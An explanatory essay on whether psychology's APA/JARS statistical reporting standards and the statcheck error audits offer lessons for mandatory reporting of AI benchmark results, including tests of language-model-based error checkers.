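# Mandatory statistical reporting for AI evaluations: the evidence from APA style in psychology journals

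## What reporting standards require and what an audit needs

A reporting standard is a written list of what a research report must state, whatever the result. Psychologists have worked under such lists for decades, most of them issued by the American Psychological Association (APA). AI developers also publish test results, usually as scores in a document released with the model. Policy debate continues over whether they should have to report these scores to a common standard, and what would make such a requirement work. Psychology offers evidence for this debate because researchers have repeatedly measured how closely journals follow the APA's rules.

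In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 400 multiple-choice science questions that each have one right option. A model card is the document a developer publishes with an AI model, including the model's evaluation results. Developers call longer versions system cards or model reports.

If a model card reports only "85% on benchmark X", an outsider can check almost none of it. The score could mean 17 right answers out of 20 or 340 out of 400. A model that got 17 of 20 could easily score ten points lower on another 20 questions of the same kind, but a model that got 340 of 400 would be very unlikely to drop that far on another 400. The reader also can't tell whether the model had one attempt at each question or ten. A rule like psychology's would help with some of this by requiring the number of questions and the margin of error. It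 would not by itself give outsiders the model's answers, and it could not show that benchmark X measures what its name suggests.

### The numbers in a test result

A small invented experiment can introduce the statistics. A psychologist gives 64 students a text to learn. Half reread it and half quiz themselves, and a week later everyone takes the same 40-mark test. Those who quizzed themselves average 24.5 marks, and those who reread the text average 22.0. In both groups the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a student's score from the group average, is 4 marks.

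An effect size measures how large a difference or relation is. Here it is 2.5 marks. Since marks on this test mean little to anyone who has not seen it, psychologists often divide the difference by the standard deviation to get Cohen's d, which here is 2.5 / 4 = 0.63. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that reporting effect sizes is useful in practice because other researchers use them to decide how many participants a follow-up study needs and to combine results across studies.

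A different group of 64 students would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation in an estimate. Here it is 4 × √(1/32 + 1/32), or 1.0 mark, and it would halve if the psychologist tested four times as many students.

The test statistic measures how far the result lies from "no difference". The psychologist divides the gap by its standard error and gets t = 2.5 / 1.0 = 2.50. Interpreting t also requires the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread of the scores. Here that is 64 scores minus two group averages, or 62. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least this far from zero if the two ways of studying made no difference. With 62 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.50 gives p = .015. With only 5, it gives a p-value slightly above .05, the threshold below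 which a result is conventionally called statistically significant.

The last statistic is the confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 marks. In APA style, the psychologist would report a difference of 2.5 marks, 95% CI [0.5, 4.5], t(62) = 2.50, p = .015, d = 0.63.

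Reports print several numbers for one finding partly because the p-value alone hides the size of the effect. Had the psychologist tested 6,400 students and found a gap of a quarter of a mark, the t would again have been 2.50 and the p-value almost the same, for a difference no teacher would notice. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, people commonly take significance to mean a large effect, and the misreadings persist "even among those with advanced statistical training". Another common error is to take p = .015 as a 1.5% chance that the two methods are equally good. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that they are equally good, so it cannot be the probability of that assumption. Reporting standards give readers the right numbers but do little to prevent such misreadings.

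### APA Style and JARS

APA Style is the set of rules in the *Publication Manual of the American Psychological Association* (2020), now in its seventh edition. Its users include students and researchers in nursing, education, business and engineering. Much of it covers headings, citations and grammar. The rules relevant to auditing are those on reporting statistics, especially the Journal Article Reporting Standards (JARS), an itemised list of what an article must report.

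JARS is newer than the APA manual. The APA appointed a working group in 2006, published its list in 2008 and added the content to the manual's sixth edition in 2010. In *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology*, Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues (2018) trace the effort to a "mounting concern with transparency in science" and place it alongside similar work in medicine, such as the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials. After ten years of use the list had gaps, so they revised it in this article, adding standards for replication studies, clinical trials, studies that follow people over time and Bayesian analyses, among others.

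Some of the revisions bear directly on what an outsider can check. Authors now sort their hypotheses into primary, secondary and exploratory ones, so that readers can judge how likely it is that a striking result among many arose by chance. Authors must also describe any changes they made to the data before analysis, such as dropping outliers. If they made the changes after the analysis had begun, they should report results with and without them, and keep the unmodified data available for verification. Rose Sokol-Chang, the publisher of the APA's journals, described a more modest benefit in a press release carried by Newswise, saying that the standards "offer a place for reviewers and editors to point".

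APA's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020), the current checklist, calls for the results of all inferential tests conducted, with exact p-values and the "minimally sufficient set of statistics" needed to construct each test, including degrees of freedom. It also calls for an effect size and a confidence interval for each test "when possible". Articles should state the intended and achieved sample sizes, any rule for stopping early, the amount of missing data, and any measures that were collected but left out. Reporting all tests and disclosing omitted measures are important because no amount of detail about published results can reveal what was left out. An equivalent list for AI would cover benchmarks that a developer ran and chose not to publish.

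These standards have no legal force. They apply to authors who submit to APA journals or to other journals that have adopted APA style. Psychological Science's *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines* (2024) require manuscripts to follow the seventh edition of the APA manual except in the placement of figures and tables, although the APA does not publish that journal. The American Journal of Psychology makes a similar request in *For Authors*, and also asks for all the statistical indices a reader needs to evaluate the work.

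APA's documents are inconsistent about how binding its reporting standards are. The checklist is headed "Information Recommended for Inclusion", and APA elsewhere describes JARS as "a guide". Yet the sixth edition of the manual, in a passage quoted in *High Impact = High Statistical Standards*, called complete reporting of tested hypotheses, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, "the minimum expectations for all APA journals". According to APA's *Transparency and Openness Statements*, authors must also include a subsection on openness that covers, among other things, reporting standards. The sample text for it includes the words "we follow JARS", which an author can write without having followed the standards.

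The rule depends on enforcement by editors and reviewers, whom Appelbaum and colleagues call the "prime movers" of adoption. An editor can send a manuscript back until it reports the degrees of freedom. A developer that publishes its own model card has no editor, so a standard carried over from psychology would be only advice unless someone else filled that role.

### Four levels of auditability

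Auditability is how fully an outsider can check a reported result. It can be split into four levels, each of which needs different information.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What a psychology article has to supply | What a benchmark score would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretation | Tell what the number means and how uncertain it is | Measure, sample size, group averages and standard deviations, effect size, confidence interval | Benchmark version, number of questions, scoring rule, attempts per question, standard error |
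| 2. Internal check | Test the printed numbers against each other | Test statistic, degrees of freedom, exact p-value | Number of questions, number right, standard error and the method behind it |
| 3. Recomputation | Derive the result again from the data | Data for each participant, exclusions, analysis code | Item-level results, analysis code and, to check the marking, the model's answers |
| 4. Rerun | Carry out the procedure again and get a new result | Materials, protocol, recruitment criteria | Exact model version, prompts, settings, tools, scoring code, the questions, access to the model |

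An internal check takes only the document and some arithmetic. If the article on the 64 students printed t(62) = 2.50 and p = .0015, one of the three numbers would have to be wrong. (A program called statcheck runs this check on thousands of articles at a time.) If the article printed only "p < .05", the check would be far weaker, because a wide range of test statistics would fit. Benchmark scores allow the same kind of test. No model can score exactly 85% on 50 questions with one attempt each, marked right or wrong, because 42 right answers make 84% and 43 make 86%. For a score of 85% on 400 such questions, the simplest formula for the standard error, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), gives 1.8 percentage points. A standard error of 0.5 points on the card would be a mistake or come from a different method.

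Recomputing a benchmark result requires item-level results, which are the model's scores on each question. With 400 questions marked right or wrong, an outsider can recalculate the 85%, attach a standard error and compare two models question by question. An outsider cannot tell from the scores alone whether a faulty marking program accepted wrong answers, so the table also lists the answers themselves.

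The closest published match to these deeper levels is *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, which journals have used since 2015 to write their openness policies. *TOP 2025* defines computational reproducibility as recomputation by an independent party, from the same data and by the same procedures, and points out that code without data is not enough. It defines replication as repeating the original procedures in a new sample. These definitions fit AI a little loosely. A psychologist cannot bring back the same 64 students as they were before they learned the text, but a developer can put the same 400 questions to the same model tomorrow if that version still exists. The new score may differ by a point or so even when nobody has made a mistake, so whoever does the rerun also needs some idea of how much scores vary between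 runs.

The levels are not strictly cumulative. If the model and benchmark are public, anyone can attempt a rerun even if the developer has released no item-level results. Without the prompts and settings, though, a different score would be hard to interpret.

Reporting standards also differ in how much they require. Grant and colleagues distinguish between disclosure, sharing with citation, and certification. Disclosure only requires researchers to state whether the data, for example, are available and, if so, where, so they can comply by saying that the data are not available. Sharing requires them to put the data in a trusted repository, and certification requires an independent party to confirm that they did so properly. The Center for Open Science's *APA joins as new signatory to TOP Guidelines* reports that the APA committed itself to disclosure requirements for data and materials,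 and encouraged the editors of its core journals to go further and require openness where ethically possible. Every AI developer could therefore comply fully with a disclosure requirement without making any score easier to recompute.

### Completeness, detection and correctness

Arguments for reporting standards tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that a standard makes reports more complete is about compliance. To test it, a researcher counts how many of the items the standard requires appear in a sample of articles, ideally comparing articles from before and after the rule took effect, or comparing the field with one that has no such rule.

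Only some of the items a reporting standard requires make errors detectable. When a paper reports an exact p-value with its test statistic and degrees of freedom, a reader can detect an error in any of the three by checking whether they are consistent. JARS also includes a paragraph on the study's implications, which allows no such check. Even detectable errors remain until somebody looks for them, and checking by hand is tedious.

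JARS does not claim that following it makes results correct. Appelbaum and colleagues write that the standards "do not specify how the science should be done". The experiment on the 64 students could satisfy every item on the list and still mislead if the students in the quiz group had seen the final test in advance. Similarly, if a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, the 85% would still pass an internal check, a recomputation and a rerun. JARS treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation of test scores, never of the test itself, so a perfectly reproducible 85% on science questions may still be poor evidence that a model can do science.

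Appelbaum and colleagues see one indirect way that reporting standards could improve research. Researchers cannot report why participants dropped out unless they recorded the reasons, so an author who reads the list while planning a study may run a better one. That seems plausible, and it would also apply to AI, where a developer that has to publish item-level results must first store them. But Appelbaum and colleagues only expect authors to behave this way and offer no measurements of whether they do.

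Keeping the claims apart also helps prevent misreading error counts. Errors in p-values can be counted only where authors print enough to recompute them, so an audit can find hundreds of errors in a journal whose authors report fully but will find none in one whose authors print only their conclusions.

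## Test results in APA form and the statcheck audits

When a psychologist writes "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", readers can check the p-value because it is redundant. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom together determine it, so anyone with a statistics program can calculate it from those two numbers.

In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a 2024 podcast episode from the Association for Psychological Science, Tilburg University methodologist Michèle Nuijten compares a mismatch between the three numbers to writing "2 plus 4 equals 5". The sum is clearly wrong, but the mistake could be the 2, the 4 or the 5. An author who types t = 1.5 instead of t = 10.5 seems to have reported a badly wrong p-value, though the conclusion may be sound. An author who prints "p < .05" when the p-value is .06 is only slightly off. Nuijten finds these small errors more suspicious, since some researchers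 may round down to improve their chances of publication.

### From a printed line to a recomputed p-value

Nuijten's colleagues had been checking more than a thousand p-values by hand when she and Sacha Epskamp decided that a program could do the job. Their program, statcheck, works only on test results that include the test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the p-value together.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps. statcheck first converts the article from PDF or HTML into plain text. It then searches the text for t, F, r, χ² and Z tests in the APA template, with the degrees of freedom in round brackets and the p-value straight after the test statistic. From the test statistic and the degrees of freedom it recalculates the p-value, and in the last step it compares this with the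 p-value the author printed. A mismatch is an inconsistency. If the mismatch also changes whether the result counts as significant at the .05 level, it is a decision inconsistency. (Nuijten and colleagues call this a gross inconsistency.)

The comparison has to allow for rounding. A t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But a t rounded to 2.0 could be anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because the lowest of these is just under .05, the reported result could be correct, and statcheck does not flag it. If the paper instead reported "t(28) = 2.00, p < .05", t would have to be between 1.995 and 2.005. Every p-value in that range is above .054, so statcheck would report a decision inconsistency. A standard meant to make results checkable therefore has to specify how many decimals authors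 must print.

By default, statcheck treats tests as two-tailed, meaning they count differences in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the p-value. If a result fails the check but would fit a one-tailed test, statcheck can pass it when "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article. This may let errors through, since the word may refer to another analysis. Statcheck always counts "p = .000" as an error because a p-value cannot be zero.

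### Errors in half of the articles

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published between 1985 and 2013. The sample covered Psychological Science, Frontiers in Psychology, five APA journals and psychology articles published by PLOS. The program found 258,105 results in 16,695 of the articles. Among the articles where it found results, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained at least one decision inconsistency. Of the individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision inconsistencies.

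The share of articles with an inconsistency is much higher than the share of inconsistent results because many articles report a lot of tests. The Journal of Personality and Social Psychology had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, because its articles contained more tests, 23 on average. Only 9.0% of its results were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates, compared with 14.0% in the PLOS articles. The same problem would affect an audit of model cards. If a rule made developers report more statistics, they would have more chances to make errors, so the share of cards with an error could rise even as the individual numbers became more reliable.

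Most of the inconsistencies did not change whether a result was significant, and Nuijten and colleagues think most of these were accidents, since nobody gains by reporting .37 instead of .38. The decision inconsistencies, which did change significance, seem less likely to be accidental. They were more common among results that authors had reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Overall, authors reported 76.6% of their results as significant, but only 74.4% of the recalculated p-values were significant.

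Some researchers may round down on purpose, and others may fail to double-check a result they were hoping for. Authors may also make mistakes in both directions equally often, while journals prefer to publish the significant results. The audit could not separate these explanations. The two percentages are also hard to compare directly, because a much smaller error will bring a p-value of .06 under the threshold than one of .78, and statcheck cannot detect how many of each kind the authors started with.

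The APA manual already required this form of reporting in 1985. Over the following 28 years, the rate of inconsistent results in the APA journals stayed flat or fell a little. In two of them, the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology and the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, the share of articles with at least one inconsistency rose, but so did the number of tests per article, from between 10 and 15 to about 30. Authors supplied the numbers reviewers needed to catch these errors, but hardly anyone checked them, and roughly one result in ten was still published with an inconsistency.

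Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found almost the same rates in a neighbouring field. They ran statcheck on 13,065 articles from thirteen journals, published between 2000 and 2023, and it could read 82,991 results in 6,268 of them. Of those 6,268 articles, 49% contained an inconsistency and 12% a decision inconsistency, and the rates changed little over the years. In 68% of the decision inconsistencies, the reported result was significant but the recalculated one was not.

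Etemady and Roettger also checked whether the errors affected the articles' conclusions. They read the sentence around the result in 164 articles with a decision inconsistency, and could tell how the result had been interpreted in 155. In 132 of those (85%), the interpretation matched the inconsistent p-value. In the other 23 it matched the recalculated one, so the reported p-value was probably a typo.

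The 85% is best read as an upper limit on harmful errors, because the text can also agree with the printed p-value when the conclusion is right. This would happen if an author ran the test correctly, got p < .001 and then mistyped the F value as 1.203 instead of 12.03.

Researchers still do not know why these errors are so common. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* (van Aert et al., 2023) found strong evidence that they are as common in papers on other subjects as in papers on COVID-19, which scientists presumably wrote under more time pressure. This is only indirect evidence about time pressure, but it does not support the idea that researchers would make fewer mistakes if they had more time.

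### Why a low detection rate is not non-compliance

The share of articles in which statcheck found anything to check varied a great deal between journals in the audit by Nuijten and colleagues.

| Journal | Articles scanned | Articles with at least one readable result | Median number of results in those articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Personality and Social Psychology | 5,108 | 85.1% | 19 |
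| Developmental Psychology | 3,379 | 77.2% | 11 |
| Psychological Science | 2,307 | 72.9% | 8 |
| Journal of Experimental Psychology: General | 1,184 | 69.3% | 17 |
| Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology | 3,519 | 68.6% | 8 |
| Journal of Applied Psychology | 2,782 | 58.9% | 6 |
| Frontiers in Psychology | 2,139 | 32.8% | 10 |
| PLOS (psychology articles) | 10,299 | 24.1% | 9 |

The third column should not be read as a compliance rate, the share of reports under a standard that contain what it requires. An article may contain no significance tests and so have nothing to report in APA form. For PLOS, the researchers automatically downloaded everything with the subject "psychology", including editorials and corrections. Some authors put their tests in tables, which APA style allows but statcheck usually cannot read. An author may also print an additional statistic between the test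 statistic and the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". Statcheck skips such a line even though it contains everything needed for the check.

The column can also overstate how consistently a journal's articles report results in APA form, because an article counts if statcheck can read just one of its results, even if twenty others lack degrees of freedom.

Measuring compliance requires finding every test an article reports, in whatever form, and checking which ones are complete. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts did this in 2011. According to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, they found that about 31% of cases in high-impact journals lacked the p-value, the degrees of freedom or the test statistic. Nobody can check those results from the printed line, and statcheck error rates do not include them.

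The linguistics count offers a rough comparison between journals with and without the rule. Eight of the thirteen journals encouraged APA style in their instructions. Etemady and Roettger added the other five because those journals publish the most experimental work, whatever their house style. The statcheck program could read results in 49% of articles from the first group and 47% from the second. The rule seems to have made little difference, perhaps because linguists learn to write "t(28) = 2.0" as students and do so wherever they publish. AI developers have no such shared habit, so a written rule might change more in AI than in linguistics.

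### The dispute over corrected p-values

In 2016 a project used statcheck to scan thousands of psychology articles and posted automatic reports about them on PubPeer, a website known until then for exposing forged data. Two of the articles were by Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern. The report on one of them listed 18 potential errors among 86 results. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, checked these and found 4 real mistakes and 14 false alarms. For the other article, he found 1 real mistake and 16 false alarms.

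Most of the false alarms came from a correction that Schmidt had applied properly. When researchers measure the same people several times, the usual F test can give a p-value that is too small. The Huynh-Feldt correction fixes this by multiplying the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which raises the p-value. Researchers customarily print the original degrees of freedom next to the corrected p-value, because fractional degrees of freedom confuse readers. Schmidt's article therefore reported F(3, 21) = 6.47, p = .017. statcheck did not account for the correction, so it calculated p = .003 from the printed numbers and flagged the result.

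Schmidt worries more about the reverse case, in which an author needed the correction but forgot it. The three reported numbers still match, so statcheck passes them. Some researchers boasted on Twitter that statcheck had found no mismatches in their papers, which could have been a bad sign.

Nuijten and colleagues acknowledged from the start that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values, but they thought such corrections were too rare to matter. They searched their 30,717 articles and found "Bonferroni", the best-known correction for running many tests, in only 96 and "Huynh-Feldt", another correction, in 9 (0.03%). Schmidt did not believe these figures. In his own collection of about 800 papers, 7.6% mentioned Bonferroni. Two of the 49 articles used to validate statcheck contained Huynh-Feldt corrections. If only 0.03% of articles had them, the chance of finding two or more in a sample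 that size would be about one in 10,000.

The developers gave a better answer in 2017, which Pleunes (2025) describes in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. They examined 5,606 results in articles they had selected for five kinds of correction. The corrections could account for 97 of the 798 inconsistent results, or 12.2%. For the Greenhouse-Geisser correction, which is closely related to Huynh-Feldt, the share was a third.

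Corrections explain only about an eighth of the inconsistencies even in articles chosen because they involve corrections, so they cannot explain most of the errors that the audits found in half of the psychology literature. But for an individual author in a field where most experiments use repeated measures, flags can still be wrong more often than right, as they were for Schmidt. The German Psychological Society asked for all incorrect entries on PubPeer to be deleted, but about seven months later Schmidt reported that they were still there.

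The APA could have prevented much of this quarrel. According to Pleunes, its manual has no guidance on reporting corrected results, and statcheck's developers have asked for examples in future editions. If authors had to print the corrected degrees of freedom, or state the correction factor beside the result, the numbers would match again. A standard for AI evaluations would have similar gaps. Two developers can calculate a standard error from the same scores by different methods, and a checker that assumes one method will flag the other developer's result as an error.

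Schmidt also draws on a reanalysis of the audit data by Daniël Lakens, who wrote the guide to effect sizes. Lakens found that most deviations were small. Many came from copying errors, from "p = .000", or from authors writing "<" instead of "=". About a tenth of the errors that made a result falsely significant came from rounding in the wrong direction, such as printing .059 as .05. Schmidt concludes that Nuijten and colleagues were wrong to call the error rate alarming. This seems fair for the 9.7% of results with any inconsistency, most of which would mislead nobody. The articles with a decision inconsistency are harder to dismiss, though some of their errors will be in the test statistic rather than the p-value.

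### How much statcheck misses

Estimates of statcheck's reliability depend heavily on what is counted. Nuijten and colleagues first validated it against 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand. The program read 67.5% of the results. Of those it missed, 201 had another number between the test statistic and the p-value, and 150 were in tables. It reported more inconsistencies than the human checkers (7.2% against 4.3%), mostly because the checkers had accepted "p = .000". The rates of decision inconsistencies were nearly equal, at 1.0% and 0.9%.

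In the 2017 validation, which used almost the same articles and a newer version of the program, statcheck detected 685 of 1,120 results, or 61.2%. It classified between 96.2% and 99.9% of those correctly, depending on the settings and the definition of an error. The statcheck website gives the same accuracy range and a detection rate of about 60%, and warns that one-tailed tests and corrected p-values may cause false alarms.

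The accuracy figures are less impressive than they sound because only 34 of the 685 results were inconsistent by the hand count. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 95% of the time. On its default settings, statcheck flagged 60 results, which included all 34 real inconsistencies and 26 false alarms. If "p = .000" and uncorrected degrees of freedom also count as errors, as the developers think they should, 52 of the 60 flags were right.

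Schmidt used the same data to argue that statcheck finds only about half of all errors. He included the 435 results the program never read and estimated how many were inconsistent, which gave 29 errors found and 27 missed. His figure doesn't contradict the developers', because theirs covers only the results that statcheck can read. The unread results matter little for estimating a field's error rate if they contain errors about as often as the others, and Nuijten and colleagues cite evidence that they do. The unread results matter more to an editor who wants to catch every error in a manuscript.

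For *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024), Ingmar Böschen, a University of Hamburg researcher who develops a rival extraction tool, tested statcheck on 187 short strings of text. The program failed to read "t(12)=1.2; p=.34" because of the semicolon. It also failed when the degrees of freedom were in square brackets or contained a comma, as in "1,234", and when Cohen's d came before the p-value. In other strings, it misread statistics it does not support as χ² tests, including R², a common measure of model fit.

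Böschen wrote these strings himself, and many of them, such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05", would never appear in a real article. They show which formats statcheck has trouble with but not how often authors use them, so they can't replace the figure of about 60% from the validation studies. His point about effect sizes is more serious, because reformers have urged psychologists for years to report them, and statcheck misses a result if the author puts an effect size in the middle of the line. Statcheck can also miss a result that contains a typo, because it leaves out lines that don't fit its template instead of flagging them as errors.

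Böschen recommends against using statcheck at all. Most researchers who have worked with it instead check its output by hand, as Groß (2020) did in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*. That seems more sensible, because a program that finds half of the errors within seconds is useful as long as nobody assumes that the results it doesn't flag are correct.

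### Running the check before publication

The audits suggest that a reporting rule does little to reduce errors unless someone checks the reported numbers. Open data may not be enough either. The Journal of Memory and Language introduced an open-data policy in 2018, and Etemady and Roettger saw no effect on the journal's rate of inconsistencies.

PsychOpen, a nonprofit publisher of psychology journals, has used statcheck for quality checks since 2017. The journal Psychological Science runs it during peer review, so authors can correct inconsistencies before publication.

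Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested whether using statcheck during peer review reduces reporting errors. They compared two journals that had adopted the program, Psychological Science and the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, with two similar journals, the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General and the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology. The second pair had never used it, according to Nature's *'Spell-Checker for Statistics' Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature*. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles and more than 147,000 statistics from before and after the first pair adopted statcheck, and the researchers preregistered their analysis plan.

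Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. It was important to compare the changes rather than the final rates, because a general improvement in psychology would have shown up in all four journals. This is the most direct evidence so far that enforcing a reporting standard reduces errors, and Nuijten and Wicherts call it "preliminary support".

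Caution is warranted in crediting statcheck with the decline in errors, because editors chose to adopt it rather than being assigned to it at random. Editors who care about statistical errors probably take other steps to reduce them. Psychological Science, for instance, had also begun awarding badges to papers with open data. Part of the decline could come from such measures, or from more careful authors choosing to submit there. The large number of statistics does not help with this problem, because only two journals made the change.

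The control journals also already differed from Psychological Science in the earlier audit. Their articles contained about 23 tests on average, compared with 9 in Psychological Science, and a much larger share of the articles had at least one inconsistency. Journals that start out this different may change differently over time, even without any intervention.

Another problem is that the researchers measured errors with the same program that the journals used to enforce the rule. An author whose results are flagged can correct them, but can also rewrite them in a form that statcheck does not recognise, or move them to a table. Böschen raises this objection and notes that many results pass the check only because the program never reads them. There is no evidence that authors evade the check on purpose. Still, it would be worth checking by hand a sample of articles from before and after the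 change, to see whether they contained fewer errors or statcheck just missed more of them. A journal could also settle whether statcheck reduces errors by running it on a random half of its submissions.

The result is still plausible, because an author who learns before publication that a p-value is wrong has good reason to fix it. But it is uncertain how much of the decline the program caused.

### AI-based checkers

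Language models may remove the need to report test results in a fixed format. Pleunes built a version of statcheck in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, finds and labels the test results in an article, and ordinary code recalculates the p-values.

He tested the program on 40 of the hand-checked articles from the validation studies. It found 805 of 869 results, or 92.6%. After he removed cases that the human checkers should not have included, such as tests without a p-value, the rate rose to 98.4%. The program also found five results the human checkers had missed. It cost about two cents per article.

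The comparison with statcheck's 61.2% is not quite fair, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose results were in tables missing from his files. Even without those articles, his program found 805 results, more than the 685 that statcheck read in the full set. Under the stricter definition of an error, the program raised only four false alarms, three of them because the model misread the sign before the p-value, for example taking "<" for ">".

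Pleunes had much less success with a second check, the GRIM test, which detects impossible averages. Suppose 30 people rate their health in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and the article reports a mean of 6.02. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and a total of 180 gives a mean of 6.00 while 181 gives 6.03, so no set of answers can produce 6.02. For means with two decimals, the test works only with fewer than 100 answers, because with more, every value is possible. For percentages with one decimal, it works up to about 1,000 answers.

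The arithmetic is trivial, but the program missed most of the impossible averages. Articles often report the mean, the number of participants and the type of scale in different paragraphs, and the model had trouble connecting them or telling whether the test applied. The first program did so well because the parts of a t test appear side by side. A reporting standard could easily require developers to put the score, the number of questions and the number of attempts in the same row of a table, where even a weak model can check them.

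More ambitious systems recompute results from a study's data instead of checking whether the printed numbers are consistent with each other, so they need access to the data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models analyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the outcomes with the original findings. They conclude that such models can automate work that has so far taken independent researchers a great deal of time.

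Other researchers have asked models to judge whole articles, with mixed results, and false alarms are one difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended far more on the model than on the journal. A checker that flags nearly every paper is useless to an editor, though these models are small by current standards.

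*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measures how many errors stronger systems catch. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, ranging from wrong statistics to unsupported causal claims. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. He then ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools.

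The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Running the same model again did not help, but different models caught different errors, and together the systems found 93. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and newer models have appeared since, so the ranking is out of date.

The benchmark does not measure how many of the systems' comments were wrong, because Litvak did not check whether the comments unrelated to his planted errors were justified. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 50 for each, and an author would have to work through all of them. A statcheck flag takes a minute to verify because it concerns three numbers on one line.

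All the systems struggled with omissions, and the seven errors that none of them caught were all deletions. In one paper Litvak had removed the information on preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A mandatory list of items should make such gaps much easier to find, since the reviewer, human or AI, would only have to check the list for blank entries.

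## Security research compared with a journal under APA rules

Statcheck's error rates leave out incompletely reported results. In *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Thomas Groß of Newcastle University counted both incomplete results and errors in his own field. Security researchers, like psychologists, often run experiments on people, for example to see whether a browser warning stops users from opening a dangerous page. Their field had no established reporting standard. Groß compared it with the Journal of Media Psychology, which he describes as subject to APA standards.

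Groß started from an earlier review of user studies published between 2006 and 2016 in ten security conferences, workshops and journals. He dropped papers without data or p-values, which left 114 papers with 1,775 tests. Two thirds of the papers came from one conference, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS). One of the papers was by Groß, and statcheck flagged it.

### Most security papers had nothing to check

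Groß ran statcheck twice, once to find test results in the standard format and once to find every p-value. He then classified each test as correct, an inconsistency, a decision error (his name for a decision inconsistency) or incomplete. A test is incomplete if the paper gives a p-value without the numbers needed to check it.

His rule for whole papers is lenient. A paper counts as incomplete only if none of its p-values comes with a complete test result. A paper that reports 30 p-values but gives the test statistic and degrees of freedom for only one counts as correct if that one result is consistent.

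Even so, 69 of the 114 papers (61%) were incomplete. (The count of 69 is from the tables, but the figure is "half" in the abstract and "nearly two thirds" in the discussion.) Of the other 45, 27 were correct, 12 contained an inconsistency and 6 contained a decision error.

The incomplete share was even higher among individual tests. Counting from Groß's tables gives 1,523 of 1,775, or 86%, while his regression model gives an expected share of 80%. For 45% of the incomplete tests, the authors reported only an exact p-value. For another 38%, they reported only that p was below .05 or some smaller threshold, and for 9% they said only that the result was non-significant.

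Several researchers published advice on methods and statistics for security studies during these years, including a list of common pitfalls in SOUPS submissions, but reporting did not become more complete. In Groß's model, the share of incompletely reported tests rises by only 0.2% a year. The raw counts suggest a larger rise, from 70% in 2006–2008 to 88% in 2014–2016, though the early figure rests on only 15 papers.

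### Why the journal had no incomplete papers

Groß reports that no paper in the Journal of Media Psychology was incomplete. He measures the gap between the two fields with Cramér's V, an effect size for categorical data that runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). V was 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.773), a very large effect. He concludes that "mandated reporting standards are an effective tool".

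The journal's data came from an editorial, *The Science of Technology and Human Behavior*, for which Elson and Przybylski (2017) scanned all 131 empirical articles the journal had published since switching to English in 2008. Statcheck found 1,036 test results in 98 of the articles, and the editorial's error rates are based on those 98.

The other 33 articles dropped out. Some probably contained no significance tests, since the journal also publishes interview studies and content analyses. Others may have had their tests in tables, or in a form that statcheck cannot read, as a footnote in the editorial warns. An article that gave p-values but no complete test result, which is what Groß means by incomplete, would have been among the 33. His comparison could not have found an incomplete paper in the journal, because the editorial had counted only articles with at least one complete result.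 (His chi-square values fit a journal sample of 99 papers, one more than the editorial's 98, with no incomplete ones.)

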